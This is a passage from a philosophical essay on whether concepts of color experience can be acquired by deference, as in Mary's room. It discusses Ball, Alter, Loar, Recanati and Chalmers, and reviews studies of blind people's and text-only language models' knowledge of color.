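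Ball answers that the Greek philosopher does discover many new facts about physics. These discoveries cannot help Alter, who grants that Mary learns no new facts. Alter needs the philosopher to also discover that matter is energy, which the philosopher has known all along. Ball does not believe that people can discover what they already know, leaving aside oddities like repressed memories. Burge's patient does not discover that arthritis is painful when his doctor corrects him about his thigh. Putnam could have mastered the concept of an elm by taking a botany class, but he would not have discovered there that elms are trees.

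Ball adds that it would be natural for Mary to say, "I never knew what it is like to see red, but now I know," whereas it would be bizarre for the philosopher to say that he never knew that matter is energy but knows it now. He thinks that a good account of Mary's case must explain why her remark is so natural, though he doesn't insist that it is true. In his view, nothing similar needs explaining in the philosopher's case.

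Ball is right about the word "discover", but his comparison of the two remarks is not quite fair. Mary talks about knowing *what* something is like, while the philosopher talks about knowing *that* something is so. After his physics lessons, the philosopher could naturally say, "I never knew what energy was, but now I know", even though he had been having thoughts about energy for some time. If Abath is right that having a concept amounts to knowing what something is, people would report a gain in mastery this way. So Alter can make sense of Mary's remark. His remaining difficulty is that we know the philosopher had to learn a good deal of physics to know what energy was, but we cannot tell what Mary had to learn from the claim that she gained mastery.

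### What Mary can work out for herself

Alter had another reason for bringing in mastery. In a later version of his argument, Jackson assumed that if truths about experience are nothing over and above physical truths, an ideal reasoner could deduce them a priori (by reasoning alone) from the physical truths. Mary knows the physical truths but apparently cannot deduce what seeing red is like, so Jackson concluded that physicalism is false.

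Alter thinks that this argument would fail at the outset if Mary's only problem were that she lacked a concept. He compares her with someone who has the concept of a prime number only because she has heard people mention prime numbers. That person can't deduce that there are infinitely many primes, however well she reasons. Her failure doesn't show that this can't be deduced a priori, but if an ideal reasoner who had mastered the concept also failed, that would be strong evidence that it can't. Alter concludes that a priori knowledge is more closely connected with mastering a concept than with possessing it, and that Jackson's argument should be about knowledgeM.

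Ball tries to find a principle that would make this work. He considers three ways to complete the sentence "If the A truths are nothing over and above the B truths, then ...", where the A truths could be those about experience and the B truths those of physics:

1. an ideal reasoner who knows the B truths can deduce the A truths from them a priori;
2. an ideal reasoner who knows the B truths, and has mastered all the concepts in both sets of truths, can deduce the A truths from them a priori;
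3. an ideal reasoner who knows the B truths can deduce the A truths from them a priori and master the concepts in the A truths by doing so.

Ball rejects the version that leaves out mastery, because some people have mistaken conceptions. A woman might think it true by definition that arthritis cannot occur in the hips. She could know every physical truth about joints and still fail to work out the truths about arthritic hips, but nobody would infer that arthritis is non-physical. Requiring the reasoner to have mastered the concepts beforehand solves this problem. But Mary has not mastered the concept of seeing red, so her failure would then be irrelevant. It would count against physicalism only if the deduction itself had to give her that mastery. Ball finds this requirement unmotivated, and the woman with the mistaken view of arthritis is a counterexample to it too.

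Alter's own example of the prime numbers seems to support Ball here. The woman who has only heard of prime numbers hasn't mastered the concept, so we can't judge what follows from what by what she can work out. The same goes for Mary. Alter saw the difficulty and noted that Gabriel Rabin had made a related point against Jackson's argument in 2011. He replied, following Chalmers, that even once Mary has seen red and mastered the concept, a complete physical description of bats or Martians would not automatically tell her whether they have experiences like hers. That may well be true, but it is a different argument, because it no longer depends on what Mary could not work out in her room.

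Yousofipour (2026), in *The Constitutive Nature of Phenomenal Concepts and the Limits of Externalism*, calls this the "backfiring" objection because it turns Mary's ignorance into a personal shortcoming that reveals nothing about the nature of the mind. He also cites Rabin's argument that if Mary had mastered the concept, she should be able to deduce what she previously could not. Yousofipour concludes that appeals to mastery are a dead end, which seems right if they are meant to rescue Jackson's argument. But the claim that only people who have seen red can master the concept of seeing red could be true whether or not physicalism is true.

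### Mastery of the piano

Ball's most general complaint is that "mastery" covers too many different things. He compares mastering a concept with mastering the piano. A virtuoso plays with speed and precision, interprets pieces well, plays well with other musicians and can improvise. Lesser pianists can lack any of these skills. Some play with great feeling but cannot manage the hardest pieces, some have excellent technique but sound mechanical, and some improvise brilliantly but cannot read music. So someone who asks how a concert went and is told only that the pianist had not fully mastered the instrument learns hardly anything, except perhaps that it was terrible.

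Ball thinks the same is true of concepts. A person who believes that one is a prime number makes a conceptual mistake rather like that of Burge's patient, but she could easily deduce that there are infinitely many primes. Whether a lack of mastery prevents someone from doing something depends on what she lacks. Saying that Mary gains mastery when she sees red doesn't settle the original dispute about whether she learns new facts, as Jackson thought, gains new abilities, as the American philosopher David Lewis thought, or becomes acquainted with something, as Tye thought.

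The example of Joe and Josie supports Ball more than Alter seems to have noticed. Josie's advantage over Joe is that she knows the theory and can explain it. Mary knows the theory of color vision better than anyone, so in this respect she is like Josie and an ordinary sighted person is like Joe. Ball mentions a distinction that the philosopher Christopher Peacocke found in Leibniz, between clear ideas, which let a person recognize instances, and distinct ideas, which let a person give an informative definition. In her room, Mary falls short of complete mastery because her idea of seeing red is distinct but not clear. Most sighted people also fall short, because their idea of it is clear but not very distinct.

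Still, Ball's comparison does not show that mastery is possible without experience. Although it is hard to generalize about pianists who have not fully mastered the piano, it is much easier to generalize about those who have never heard a sound. People who have never seen red likewise share something definite, and Ball himself includes abilities they lack among the things mastery can involve. He has shown that "she has not mastered the concept" explains Mary's situation poorly, but a defender of Alter's view can accept this and name the particular abilities Mary lacks.

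### The abilities that make up mastery

The abilities that depend on sight vary from concept to concept. A man blind from birth can recognize squares by touch, imagine how they feel and compare them with other shapes. Macdonald argues that the man's concept of a square is the same as sighted people's, partly because very young infants can match shapes they feel with shapes they see without having learned to associate them. There is therefore little reason to deny that he has mastered the concept of a square, but he has no other sense to rely on for red.

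Having an experience of seeing red is not enough to recognize it as an experience of seeing red. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin imagined a scientist called Marianna who leaves a black-and-white room like Mary's for a room with unlabeled splashes of paint on the walls. Marianna can look at a red splash and wonder whether this is what it is like to see red. Ball points out that she could find out by learning the chemical composition of the paint. She could also ask someone. Until she does either, she can have the experience without knowing that it is the one people call "seeing red". So even a sighted person usually needs other people to master this concept, because they teach her which of her experiences the words describe.

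Mastery of the concept of seeing red could include at least the following abilities. An ability on this list "needs sight" if a person normally must have seen colors to have it, so Mary lacks such abilities in her room, as a blind man does.

- Recognizing one's own experience of red, without instruments or help, needs sight. Recognizing that somebody else is seeing red does not, since a blind man can ask her, or give her some labeled objects and find out which she picks.
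- Imagining seeing red needs sight. Ball counts the ability to imagine seeing red things as part of mastering the concept of red, and Tye in his earlier work made a disposition to form images of red part of having the phenomenal concept at all. But a sighted person who could not form visual images would presumably still understand "seeing red" quite well, so this ability may not be essential.
- Comparing seeing red with other experiences needs sight only in part. A blind man can work out new comparisons from those that other people have told him about. What he cannot do is compare the experiences directly, as a sighted person does when she looks at two shades that nobody has ever described to her.
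- Inferring things from the fact that someone is seeing red does not need sight. A blind man can infer that she is having a visual experience, that it is not an experience of green, and that there is probably something red in front of her unless she is dreaming. Mary could infer much more than most sighted people can.
- Knowing what it is like to see red needs sight, according to nearly everyone except de Sá Pereira. If Lewis was right that this knowledge consists of abilities such as recognizing and imagining the experience, it does not belong on the list as a separate item. If Jackson was right, it is knowledge of a further fact, and a person could not get it from any of the other abilities unless they came with the experience itself.

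## The view that deference fixes what is meant but not how the thinker thinks of it

Ball and Alter both grant that Mary has the ordinary concept of seeing red while she is still in her room, though Alter does so only for the sake of argument. Other philosophers separate what a person thinks about from how she thinks about it. On their view, the community's use of "seeing red" settles which experience the words refer to, and helps settle whether it is true to say that a blind man believes ripe tomatoes make people see red. But it does not settle how he thinks of that experience, so he and a sighted friend can think about the same experience in different ways.

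### Loar's two kinds of content

The American philosopher Brian Loar gave an influential version of this view in *Social Content and Psychological Content* (1988). He agreed with Burge that the truth of an ordinary belief report depends partly on how the community uses the words in it. Burge's patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, but the same report would be false if he lived where "arthritis" covered more ailments. Such a report captures the belief's social content. But we also explain what people do by how their beliefs combine with one another and with their desires, and two beliefs that we would report in the same words can combine differently. Loar called whatever distinguishes beliefs in these explanations their psychological content.

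Davies (2009), in *Narrow content in the philosophy of mind*, discusses Loar's examples, including one about Pierre, a character borrowed from Kripke. In France, Pierre hears about a city called Londres and comes to believe that it is pretty. Later he visits an attractive part of London, without realizing that it is the same city, and decides that London is pretty. An English speaker would report both beliefs as the belief that London is pretty. But Pierre might believe that Buckingham Palace is in Londres and not in London, in which case he wouldn't look for it during his visit. Another character, Paul, is well acquainted with cats but thinks they are called "chats". He has also heard about animals called "cats", which he takes to be a different kind, so he has two beliefs that we would report as the belief that all cats have tails.

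Loar concluded that although Burge's patient and his doctor both believe that the patient has arthritis in his ankles, it does not follow that their beliefs have the same psychological content. He also concluded that the patient's beliefs could have the same psychological content in both of Burge's communities, even though we would report them differently. Davies points out that if someone gave the patient an ointment for arthritis, he would rub it on his thigh in either community. Psychological content is therefore a kind of narrow content, while social content is wide.

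The distinction allows a reply to Ball's argument that Mary and her colleagues share beliefs about red, namely that they may share only the social content. Similarly, a blind man and his sighted friend can both believe that the ripe tomatoes are the red ones, but if they have to fetch one, the friend will look and the blind man will ask or feel.

Ball could accept the difference in behavior and say that the two men have the same concept but different conceptions. To disagree with him, Loar needs psychological content to be more than the sum of what a person believes. In *Consciousness and Meaning*, a review of Loar's collected essays, Levine doubts that Loar managed this. Loar identified psychological content largely with a concept's role in a person's thinking. It seems reasonable to require anyone with the concept of a bachelor to believe that bachelors are unmarried. But if people also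 had to agree about how bachelors live, hardly any two would have the same concept. Loar needed to say which parts of a concept's role determine its psychological content, and Levine finds little more than a hope that someone could.

Davies discusses a related problem raised by Derk Pereboom. Alfred and his French counterpart have exactly the same beliefs about a disease that one calls "arthritis" and the other "arthrite". They seem to think of it in the same way. Yet if Alfred learned the French word, he might wonder whether arthrite is arthritis, just as Pierre might wonder whether London is Londres. If the possibility of wondering this is enough to make two concepts different, people who speak different languages can never think of anything in the same way. Davies replies that Alfred might treat a shoulder for arthritis but not for arthrite. But Alfred would do that only after learning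 both words, so this does not show that he and his counterpart differed beforehand. The problem is less serious for color, because the blind man and his friend differ in much more than their words.

Loar also thought that public language has no sentences for reporting psychological content. Michael McKinsey disagrees, because he thinks some words have narrow meanings and that we can build reports entirely from these words. It may be easier to report how the blind man thinks of red than how his friend does. "The experience sighted people have when they look at ripe tomatoes" comes fairly close to the blind man's way of thinking of it, whereas the friend would probably have to say "this" and point to a tomato.

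### Whether one belief can have both contents

In *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, Pitt thinks Loar conceded too much to Burge. He changes Paul's story so that Paul believes some of the animals people call cats are really giant salamanders that mimic cats. Paul sees his neighbor's pet in the yard and mutters that the cat is stalking crickets again. His aunt Lydia overhears him and reports that he believes a cat is stalking crickets. If her report is literally true, Paul believes there is a feline mammal in the yard. But he has a feline amphibian in mind, and he knows that no mammal is an amphibian. Loar would have to say that one of Paul's beliefs has two contents that contradict each other. Pitt thinks such beliefs would be everywhere on Loar's account, because people often understand words differently from those around them.

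Loar could avoid the contradiction if psychological content could not be true or false. Many philosophers think this of narrow content in general, as Chalmers notes in *The Components of Content*. But Loar wanted psychological content to capture how a person takes the world to be, and Paul takes there to be an amphibian in the yard, which can be true or false.

The blind man's case is less awkward because his own way of thinking about seeing red, though thin, need not conflict with the public meaning of his words. Pitt is suspicious of giving a belief two contents even when they are compatible, and he would keep only the one that depends on the thinker.

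On Pitt's view, the blind man can still have the concept his friend has, because a person doesn't need to have an experience to grasp a concept of it. Pitt once knew a woman born without a sense of smell, and after many conversations he decided that her grasp of the concept of olfactory experience was no different from his. Both would have explained that it is a kind of sensory experience that involves the nose and that people often confuse with taste. She didn't know what smelling is like, but Pitt holds that this knowledge is not conceptual at all. So he agrees with Ball about what experience is needed for, but he doesn't rely on deference. His example would be more convincing if it concerned a particular smell. People can say plenty about smell in general, but most could say very little about how the smell of lavender differs from that of roses, and red is more like lavender in this respect.

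### Thinking of something through other people's words

In *Deferential Concepts*, Recanati (2000) separates reference from ways of thinking without giving a belief two contents. In his version of Burge's story, a doctor tells a woman that she has arthritis, and she tells her husband "I have arthritis", though she has no idea what arthritis is. Keith Donnellan had suggested that she believes only that she has an ailment called "arthritis". Recanati thinks she believes exactly what the doctor believes but thinks of the disease differently, as what the doctor calls "arthritis".

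Recanati compares this with "I" and "you". When the doctor tells the woman "You have arthritis" and she says "I have arthritis", both are talking about her. "I" refers to whoever is speaking, but a woman who thinks "I have arthritis" is not thinking about the word "I". Following the philosopher David Kaplan, Recanati calls the rule for finding an expression's reference its character, and what the rule yields its content. The character of a deferential concept involves a word and its users. He writes such a concept as R<sub>x</sub>(s), where s is a word and x is the person or community the thinker relies on. Its content is whatever s means for x. The woman's concept is R<sub>doctor</sub>(arthritis), and its content is simply arthritis.

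This differs from a description such as "the tree called an elm". If people called beeches "elms", the description would be true of beeches, but Putnam's concept of an elm would still apply only to elms, since his actual community uses the word for elms.

Recanati distinguishes deferential concepts from basic ones, which people can use to pick out ordinary examples for themselves. The forester has a basic concept of elms and Putnam has a deferential one, but the two concepts have the same content. A person can defer to someone who is herself deferring, so a blind child could learn "red" from a blind parent. But the chain must end with someone who does not rely on others. Recanati's account implies that "red" would have no content if everyone used it deferentially.

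Deference also extends what people can think about. Recanati quotes Kaplan's remark that his color-blind dog cannot think that Kaplan is wearing a red shirt, but a color-blind colleague can think even that Aristotle wore one. Kaplan says the colleague can do this because language supplies what is missing from his own experience.

Recanati originally proposed that a learner puts a poorly understood word inside something like mental quotation marks, which are either there or not. Andrew Woodfield objected that people come to understand words gradually. Recanati agreed and revised his account. In the new version, when someone picks up a word, the word itself becomes a deferential concept in her thinking. If she later encounters what it applies to, she gains another concept from doing so, and the two gradually merge. Recanati admitted he could not say how they merge.

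### Four concepts of red experience

Chalmers's community relational concept is similar to Recanati's deferential concepts, but its reference depends on the experiences red things cause in people rather than on what people mean by a word. *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* distinguishes it from three other concepts that can refer to the same quality of experience. The four concepts do not all refer to the same quality when the thinker is an otherwise ordinary person whose experiences of red and green are the reverse of everyone else's.

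| Concept | What it picks out | For a red/green-inverted person | For a person blind from birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community relational | The quality that typical red things cause in normal members of the thinker's community | The quality other people experience when they look at tomatoes | The same quality |
| Individual relational | The quality that typical red things cause in the thinker | The quality other people experience when they look at grass | Normally nothing |
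| Demonstrative | Whatever quality the thinker is attending to ("this quality") | In front of a tomato, the quality other people experience when they look at grass | A quality of touch or sound, for example, but never the quality of red |
| Pure phenomenal | The quality itself, as it feels | The quality of red, but she learns it from grass | She cannot have this concept of red |

The individual concept may still refer to something for some blind people. Chalmers lets Mary use relational concepts in her room, presumably because red things would cause the quality in her if she saw them. Someone blind from cataracts that a surgeon could remove may be in the same position.

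The inverted person relies on her community successfully and has seen colors all her life, but she wrongly believes that other people experience the same quality she does when they look at tomatoes. When she looks at a tomato and reports a "red experience", her report is false if the phrase expresses the community concept, and she has no way of noticing. Her report is true if the phrase expresses the individual concept. Chalmers thinks it could express either. He adds that such people may exist, since Martine Nida-Rümelin has argued from the genetics of color blindness that a small part of the population may be inverted. A blind man does not make the inverted person's mistake, because he has no pure phenomenal concept to attach to "red".

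Chalmers uses what Mary learns to argue that the pure concept differs from the other three. When she sees a tomato, she learns that the quality red things cause in others is such-and-such, where "such-and-such" expresses her new concept. She also learns that the quality she is now attending to is such-and-such, so her new concept cannot simply mean "this quality". Chalmers compares her with Jack, whose friend Jill shows him her favorite shape. Jack can think that her favorite shape is this shape, whatever it is, but he learns something more when he thinks that this shape is a circle.

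The case of Inverted Mary makes clearer what the community concept lacks. She is physically identical to Mary, but she and everyone around her have red and green experiences reversed. In their rooms, both women say that tomatoes cause red experiences, but they refer to different qualities, much as speakers on Earth and Twin Earth refer to different liquids. Suppose Mary, while still in her room, believes that her mother is having a red experience. Her belief is about the right quality, but for all she can tell, her mother's experience might be like the one tomatoes cause in Inverted Mary's community. Once Mary has the pure phenomenal concept, she can use it to form a belief that rules this out.

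Yousofipour uses these distinctions to answer Ball and Tye. He grants that a blind person can have the relational concept by deferring, but says that nobody can form the pure concept by borrowing a sighted person's experience. He compares the experience to ink in which the thinker writes the concept. Pitt would reject this, because he thinks a sensation can no more be part of a concept than a smell can be part of a sound. But Pitt accepts that one needs the experience to know what it is like, so he and Yousofipour disagree mainly about whether what a blind person lacks is a concept. Chalmers also assumes in his argument that what experiences are like does not follow a priori from physical facts, which de Sá Pereira would deny.

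### Veillet's defense and the two sets of thoughts

Bénédicte Veillet (2012) defends phenomenal concepts against Ball and Tye more directly. She agrees that if people could have these concepts by deferring to others, they would not need the experience, but she denies that Burge's arguments show they can. On her account, Mary has one concept of red experience in her room and gains another when she sees red. Ball and Tye thought this as implausible as saying that Burge's patient had a private concept of tharthritis until his doctor corrected him.

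The comparison is not very close. Someone who says that the patient was thinking of tharthritis must deny that he had the ordinary concept, and must reinterpret his agreement that he was wrong. Veillet can say that Mary keeps the concept she shares with others and gains a new one, and nobody needs to correct her. But this only allows for a concept that Mary could not have had in her room. Defenders of Veillet's view need something like Chalmers's account of the concept to show that deference could not have supplied it.

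Ball objected that sighted people do not notice having two sets of thoughts about red. Recanati's comparison with recognition suggests why they might not. A man who recognizes someone he met last week brings together a concept of the person he met and a concept of the person in front of him, but he isn't aware of two people or two sets of thoughts, and would be only if he failed to recognize her. Most sighted people learn the word "red" while looking at red things, so they rarely have a reason to keep the two concepts separate.

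If the person with inverted color experience found out about her condition, she would conclude that what others call a red experience is the kind she has when she looks at grass. This discovery is hard to describe if she has only one concept of red experience. So the two concepts need not always go together, contrary to what Ball's objection assumed, and the second can help explain someone's reasoning.

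Saying that the concepts merge has a drawback. If a sighted person normally thinks about red with a merged concept, then she and a blind man use different concepts. They can still agree that tomatoes are red, because their concepts refer to the same color, but Ball could say that they seem to agree more fully than that.

### Thoughts about the world and thoughts about words

Burge opposed readings like Donnellan's, on which the patient's belief is about the word "arthritis". He held that we should take people's words literally unless there is reason not to. The patient is not deceitful or generally confused, and his earlier remarks about arthritis were not odd. People also use the words they misunderstood to describe their old mistakes. Burge, for example, said that he used to believe a fortnight was ten days. It would be strange to take this as a report about a word alone, since someone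 who believed it might turn up four days early.

Recanati can accept all this, because on his account the patient's belief is about a disease. He also avoids two of O'Madagain's objections to the description "whatever the experts mean". A patient and a doctor can disagree, because their concepts have the same content. A small child can use a deferential concept without having the concept of meaning, just as she can use "I" without having the concept of a speaker. Chalmers's community concept is not about words either. A small child could hardly spell out what "normal members of my community" means, but Chalmers offers the phrase only as a rough gloss.

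Pitt doubts that the ways we naturally report beliefs are evidence of what people believe. His example is Marge, who says that people should judge a diamond by the number of its faucets. We would naturally say that Marge believes diamonds have faucets, but on reflection nobody thinks she believes this. She was thinking of facets and used the wrong word.

He is right that a report can be natural without being literally true. But Burge also relied on how people respond to correction, and Marge would respond differently from his patient. Once she understood her mistake, she would say that she had meant facets all along and would keep her opinion of diamonds, whereas the blind man who was wrong about limes changes his mind about them.

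## What blind people and text-only models learn about color from language

The blind man who thinks limes are red and then accepts correction is a thought experiment. Psychologists have been asking real blind people about color since the 1970s, and researchers have recently put similar questions to language models. The answers help show how much a blind person must take from others when she thinks about red, and how much she understands for herself.

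In 1985, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a blind child. At the age of four, she knew that color is a property of physical objects and that people can perceive it only with their eyes, according to Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*. Blind children generally start to use color words at about the same age as sighted children. Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, cite evidence that blind children also hear much the same language as sighted children, including purely visual words. So Kelli probably heard plenty of talk about color, although she could not check any of it by looking.

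### The colors of particular things

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 people blind from birth with two sighted groups of 20 and 35 people. According to Inverse, participants ordered animals by size and height, sorted them by shape, skin texture and color, and picked the odd one out of a set. Blind participants did about as well as sighted participants on most of these tasks, but their knowledge had gaps. Blind and sighted participants both judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. According to *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), blind participants also had significant trouble sorting the animals by color.

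In a closer study of color in 2021, Kim, Bedny and two colleagues asked 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people to name a common color of each of 54 objects. Only half of the blind participants said bananas are yellow, while nearly all the sighted participants did, as Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*. Blind people were also less likely to say stop signs are red, according to the study's abstract in Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way*.

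Not everyone learns that bananas are yellow, because sighted people rarely need to tell each other so and are more likely to mention the color of a green one. Hauptman and colleagues point out that some of the smaller language models give "green" as the color of a banana because writers name unusual colors more often. Blind people don't seem to make that mistake. Most of them agree that school buses are yellow, which they must have heard from other people.

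Some blind people know an object's color but make little use of it. Most of the blind participants in a 2007 study by Connolly and colleagues could accurately name the colors of fruits and vegetables, though a few could not. But they did not use color to sort fruits and vegetables into groups. Something similar may happen with animals' appearance. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind people's judgments of how alike two birds are, such as a crow and a dove, agreed poorly with sighted people's. Loar's psychological content would capture this kind of difference, since a blind and a sighted person can both believe that carrots are orange, even though the belief may affect only how the sighted person groups vegetables.

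Beliefs about the colors of particular things look deferential in the way Putnam's beliefs about elms were. A person who has never seen a banana cannot work out from its taste, shape or smell that it is yellow, so she has to take someone's word for it. The tasks recorded which colors people named and did not test whether they would change their answers when corrected, though they probably would.

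### Why things have the colors they do

Participants in the 2021 study also judged how likely two things of the same kind were to have the same color. Blind and sighted people both thought this likely for natural things, such as two strawberries, and for manufactured things whose color serves a purpose, such as two stop signs. They thought it much less likely for two cars or two books. So a blind person could be confident that two bananas are the same color without being able to say which color.

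To rule out the possibility that people were remembering what they had heard about strawberries and cars, the researchers also asked about invented objects. Participants imagined a remote island whose inhabitants used green gems called "Enlys" for power and yellow devices called "Kanpas" to spray odorless chemicals in their homes. Blind and sighted people again made very similar judgments about whether another object of the same kind would have the same color. With real objects, the blind participants had distinguished natural things from cars and books somewhat less sharply than the sighted participants had, but this difference disappeared with the invented ones.

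Finally, the researchers asked why various objects have the colors they do. For natural objects, about a third of the participants in each group said it just is that way, and about as many described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For things like books and cars, 64 percent of one group and 44 percent of the other said the color was a matter of taste. For things like stop signs, about half of each group mentioned convention, and a quarter said the color makes the object easier to see.

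In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), senior researcher Marina Bedny said that talking to people conveys in-depth understanding "better than arbitrary color facts". Locke's followers would have expected the opposite, because they thought a blind person could learn by rote that marigolds are yellow but would never understand color in any depth.

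Participants may have needed to know very little about color to answer the questions on matching. Anyone who knows that strawberries resemble one another in most respects can infer that they share a color, even if she thinks of color only as some property or other. But this doesn't explain why blind people mentioned visibility when they talked about stop signs.

*Why blueberries are blue* (Kim and Bedny, 2020) investigates why people call blueberries blue when the inside is white. In the study, 20 people blind from birth and 15 sighted people heard about new objects that had one color on the outside and another on the inside, or one color by day and another at night, and chose a color word for each. Both groups normally chose the outside color and the daytime color, but if an object was made for use at night, both chose its nighttime color. The blind participants therefore understood that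 the color word people use for an object depends on when and how they usually look at it.

Hauptman and colleagues also tested this sort of reasoning by asking 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colors various manufactured objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, chosen so that having many colors would help one object do its job but be useless or distracting on the other. For example, a fairy tale book was paired with an instruction manual, and fruit candies with mild painkillers. Blind and sighted people both gave higher numbers for the books and candies, by the same margin. A separate group of 20 sighted people had rated how much having many colors would help each object do its job. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the sighted participants' estimates and 0.82 with the blind participants', where 1 means identical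 rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

The two groups gave different kinds of reasons. A sighted participant said that the fairy tale books at home are colorful. A blind participant said that such books are usually for children and that "colors grab a kid's attention". Someone in the blind group also said that a manual would need to be one color so that people could find it among other booklets. The participant doesn't seem to have heard this from anyone. It may not be true, but it is a sensible inference for someone who understands what colors are for.

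Someone blind from birth has to learn from other people that bright colors attract attention. But this knowledge is her own in a way that knowing the color of bananas is not, because she can apply it to things nobody has told her about and give reasons for her answer. In this respect she is more like Burge's doctor than his patient. Drawing such inferences is also part of mastering the concept, and these experiments suggest that blind people have a good deal of that mastery.

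### Which colors are alike

Blind people also know how colors relate to one another. *Consensus Paper* reports that they can say red is closer to orange than to green, and that they know colors form a circle. Researchers have been finding such agreement between blind and sighted people since a 1978 study by Gloria Marmor, but the agreement is far from complete. *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (2026) reports an experiment in which sighted people categorized colors fairly consistently, while blind people varied much more. The differences among the blind participants seemed to depend on how much experience they had with color words.

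Knowledge of color similarities falls between knowing that bananas are yellow and understanding why children's books are colorful. A blind person has to be told that orange comes between red and yellow, because she has no independent reason to put it there. But once she has learned the order of the colors around the color circle, she can compare pairs nobody has mentioned to her. The order also matters to philosophers, because David Rosenthal, who developed higher-order thought theory, explains what mental qualities are by how they resemble and differ from one another.

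Blind people seem to pick up even loose color associations from conversation with sighted people. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) reports that many people blind from birth connect colors with adjectives much as sighted people do, for example red with "hot" and blue with "cold". *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that people blind since early in life also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people. So people can learn this association through language, but seeing colors apparently strengthens it.

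Some research concerns seeing itself, which is closer to the concept of seeing red. Bedny and others found in 2019 that blind and sighted adults judge the similarity in meaning of visual words, such as "sparkle" and "glimpse", almost identically. Speed and colleagues asked 17 blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers to rate how much people experience the things named by 100 nouns, including "peacock", "cello" and "lemon", through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body. The blind group's ratings for sight did not differ from the sighted group's, although the blind group rated touch higher for everything except animals. A few of the blind participants had lost their sight after their first birthday, one at age five, so they may have had some visual memories.

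In the usual version of this task, people rate how much they themselves experience things by seeing. Speed and colleagues assumed that blind people would answer zero for everything on that version, so they asked how much people in general do. The ratings show that blind people know what others see, as the community concept of seeing red would require.

### What text alone contains

A language model trained only on text can learn about color only from words. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared the positions of color terms in such models with the positions of the colors in CIELAB, a standard system in which the distance between two colors roughly matches how different they look to sighted people. The two arrangements partly corresponded. Simple counts of which words occur near each other also gave some correspondence,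 but the language models gave more, especially for warm colors.

A few years later, Raja Marjieh and colleagues compared models' similarity judgments with people's. *Analyzing the Roles of Language and Vision in Learning from Limited Data* (2024) cites their work as evidence that text-based models correspond well with people on color, taste and timbre. It no longer seems surprising that a model can produce the sentence "Red is more like orange than like green," but it is less clear how much of the structure of color a text-only model contains.

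Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for this structure inside five text-only models and one that also takes images. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer turns a description such as "dark green" into a long list of numbers. For every pair of descriptions, they measured how similar the two lists were and how close the two colors are in CIELAB. They then scored how well the two sets of similarities matched, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match.

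The match was weak. In samples of 122 English descriptions, the best layer of each text-only model scored between 0.20 and 0.26, and the last layer between 0.08 and 0.17. Descriptions that contained a basic color word, like "bright red", scored between 0.31 and 0.41 in the best layer, and those without one, like "dull teal", never scored above 0.10. The models arranged colors more consistently across languages. When Loyola and colleagues compared how each text-only model arranged the same colors described in two languages, the average match was between 0.60 and 0.71 at the start of the model and between 0.29 and 0.56 at the end. They conclude that the models acquire a structure that languages share because people everywhere talk about colors in similar ways, and that this structure only loosely follows how colors look.

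That conclusion may be a little too pessimistic. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell warm colors from cool ones using the numbers in a single layer, and the best was right 96.7 percent of the time. The models therefore contain much of the information, even if it doesn't dominate the overall arrangement. But telling warm from cool is easy when the description contains the word "green". The models were also far smaller than the leading ones.

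Text also contains a source of information about color that ordinary conversation lacks. Web pages specify colors with hex codes, which state how much red, green and blue light a screen should emit. The code for white, for example, is #FFFFFF. These codes often appear along with text about whatever the page shows, so a model trained on web pages has something like measurements of color as well as what people say about it. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4 with several hundred students who had rated how strongly they associated each of 71 color patches with concepts such as "carrot", "sky" and "justice". They gave GPT-4 the hex codes in place of the patches. Across 70 concepts, its ratings correlated with the students' at 0.71 on average, while ratings from two halves of the student group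 correlated at 0.93. GPT-4 did best where the students agreed most.

This is impressive for a system that had only the codes to work from. But it makes text-only models a less reliable guide to what blind people could learn by talking, since few people learn hex codes in conversation.

### The same task for people and a model

Hauptman and colleagues also gave their questions about fairy tale books and painkillers to a text-only version of GPT-4. Like the human participants' estimates, its estimates were higher for objects that would benefit from having many colors. The researchers compared the groups by correlating their estimates for all 60 objects, and also by correlating the differences between the estimates for the two objects in each pair.

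| Comparison | All 60 objects | Differences within the 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 with sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 (not significant) |

Sighted people agreed with one another more than with blind people, probably because they could remember books and candies they had seen. The results for differences within pairs are more puzzling, because GPT-4 agreed with the blind participants but not reliably with the sighted ones. Hauptman and colleagues take this to suggest that blind people and GPT-4 learn from language in partly different ways. It could just as well suggest that they share something sighted people lack. With only 30 pairs, it is hard to be sure of either explanation.

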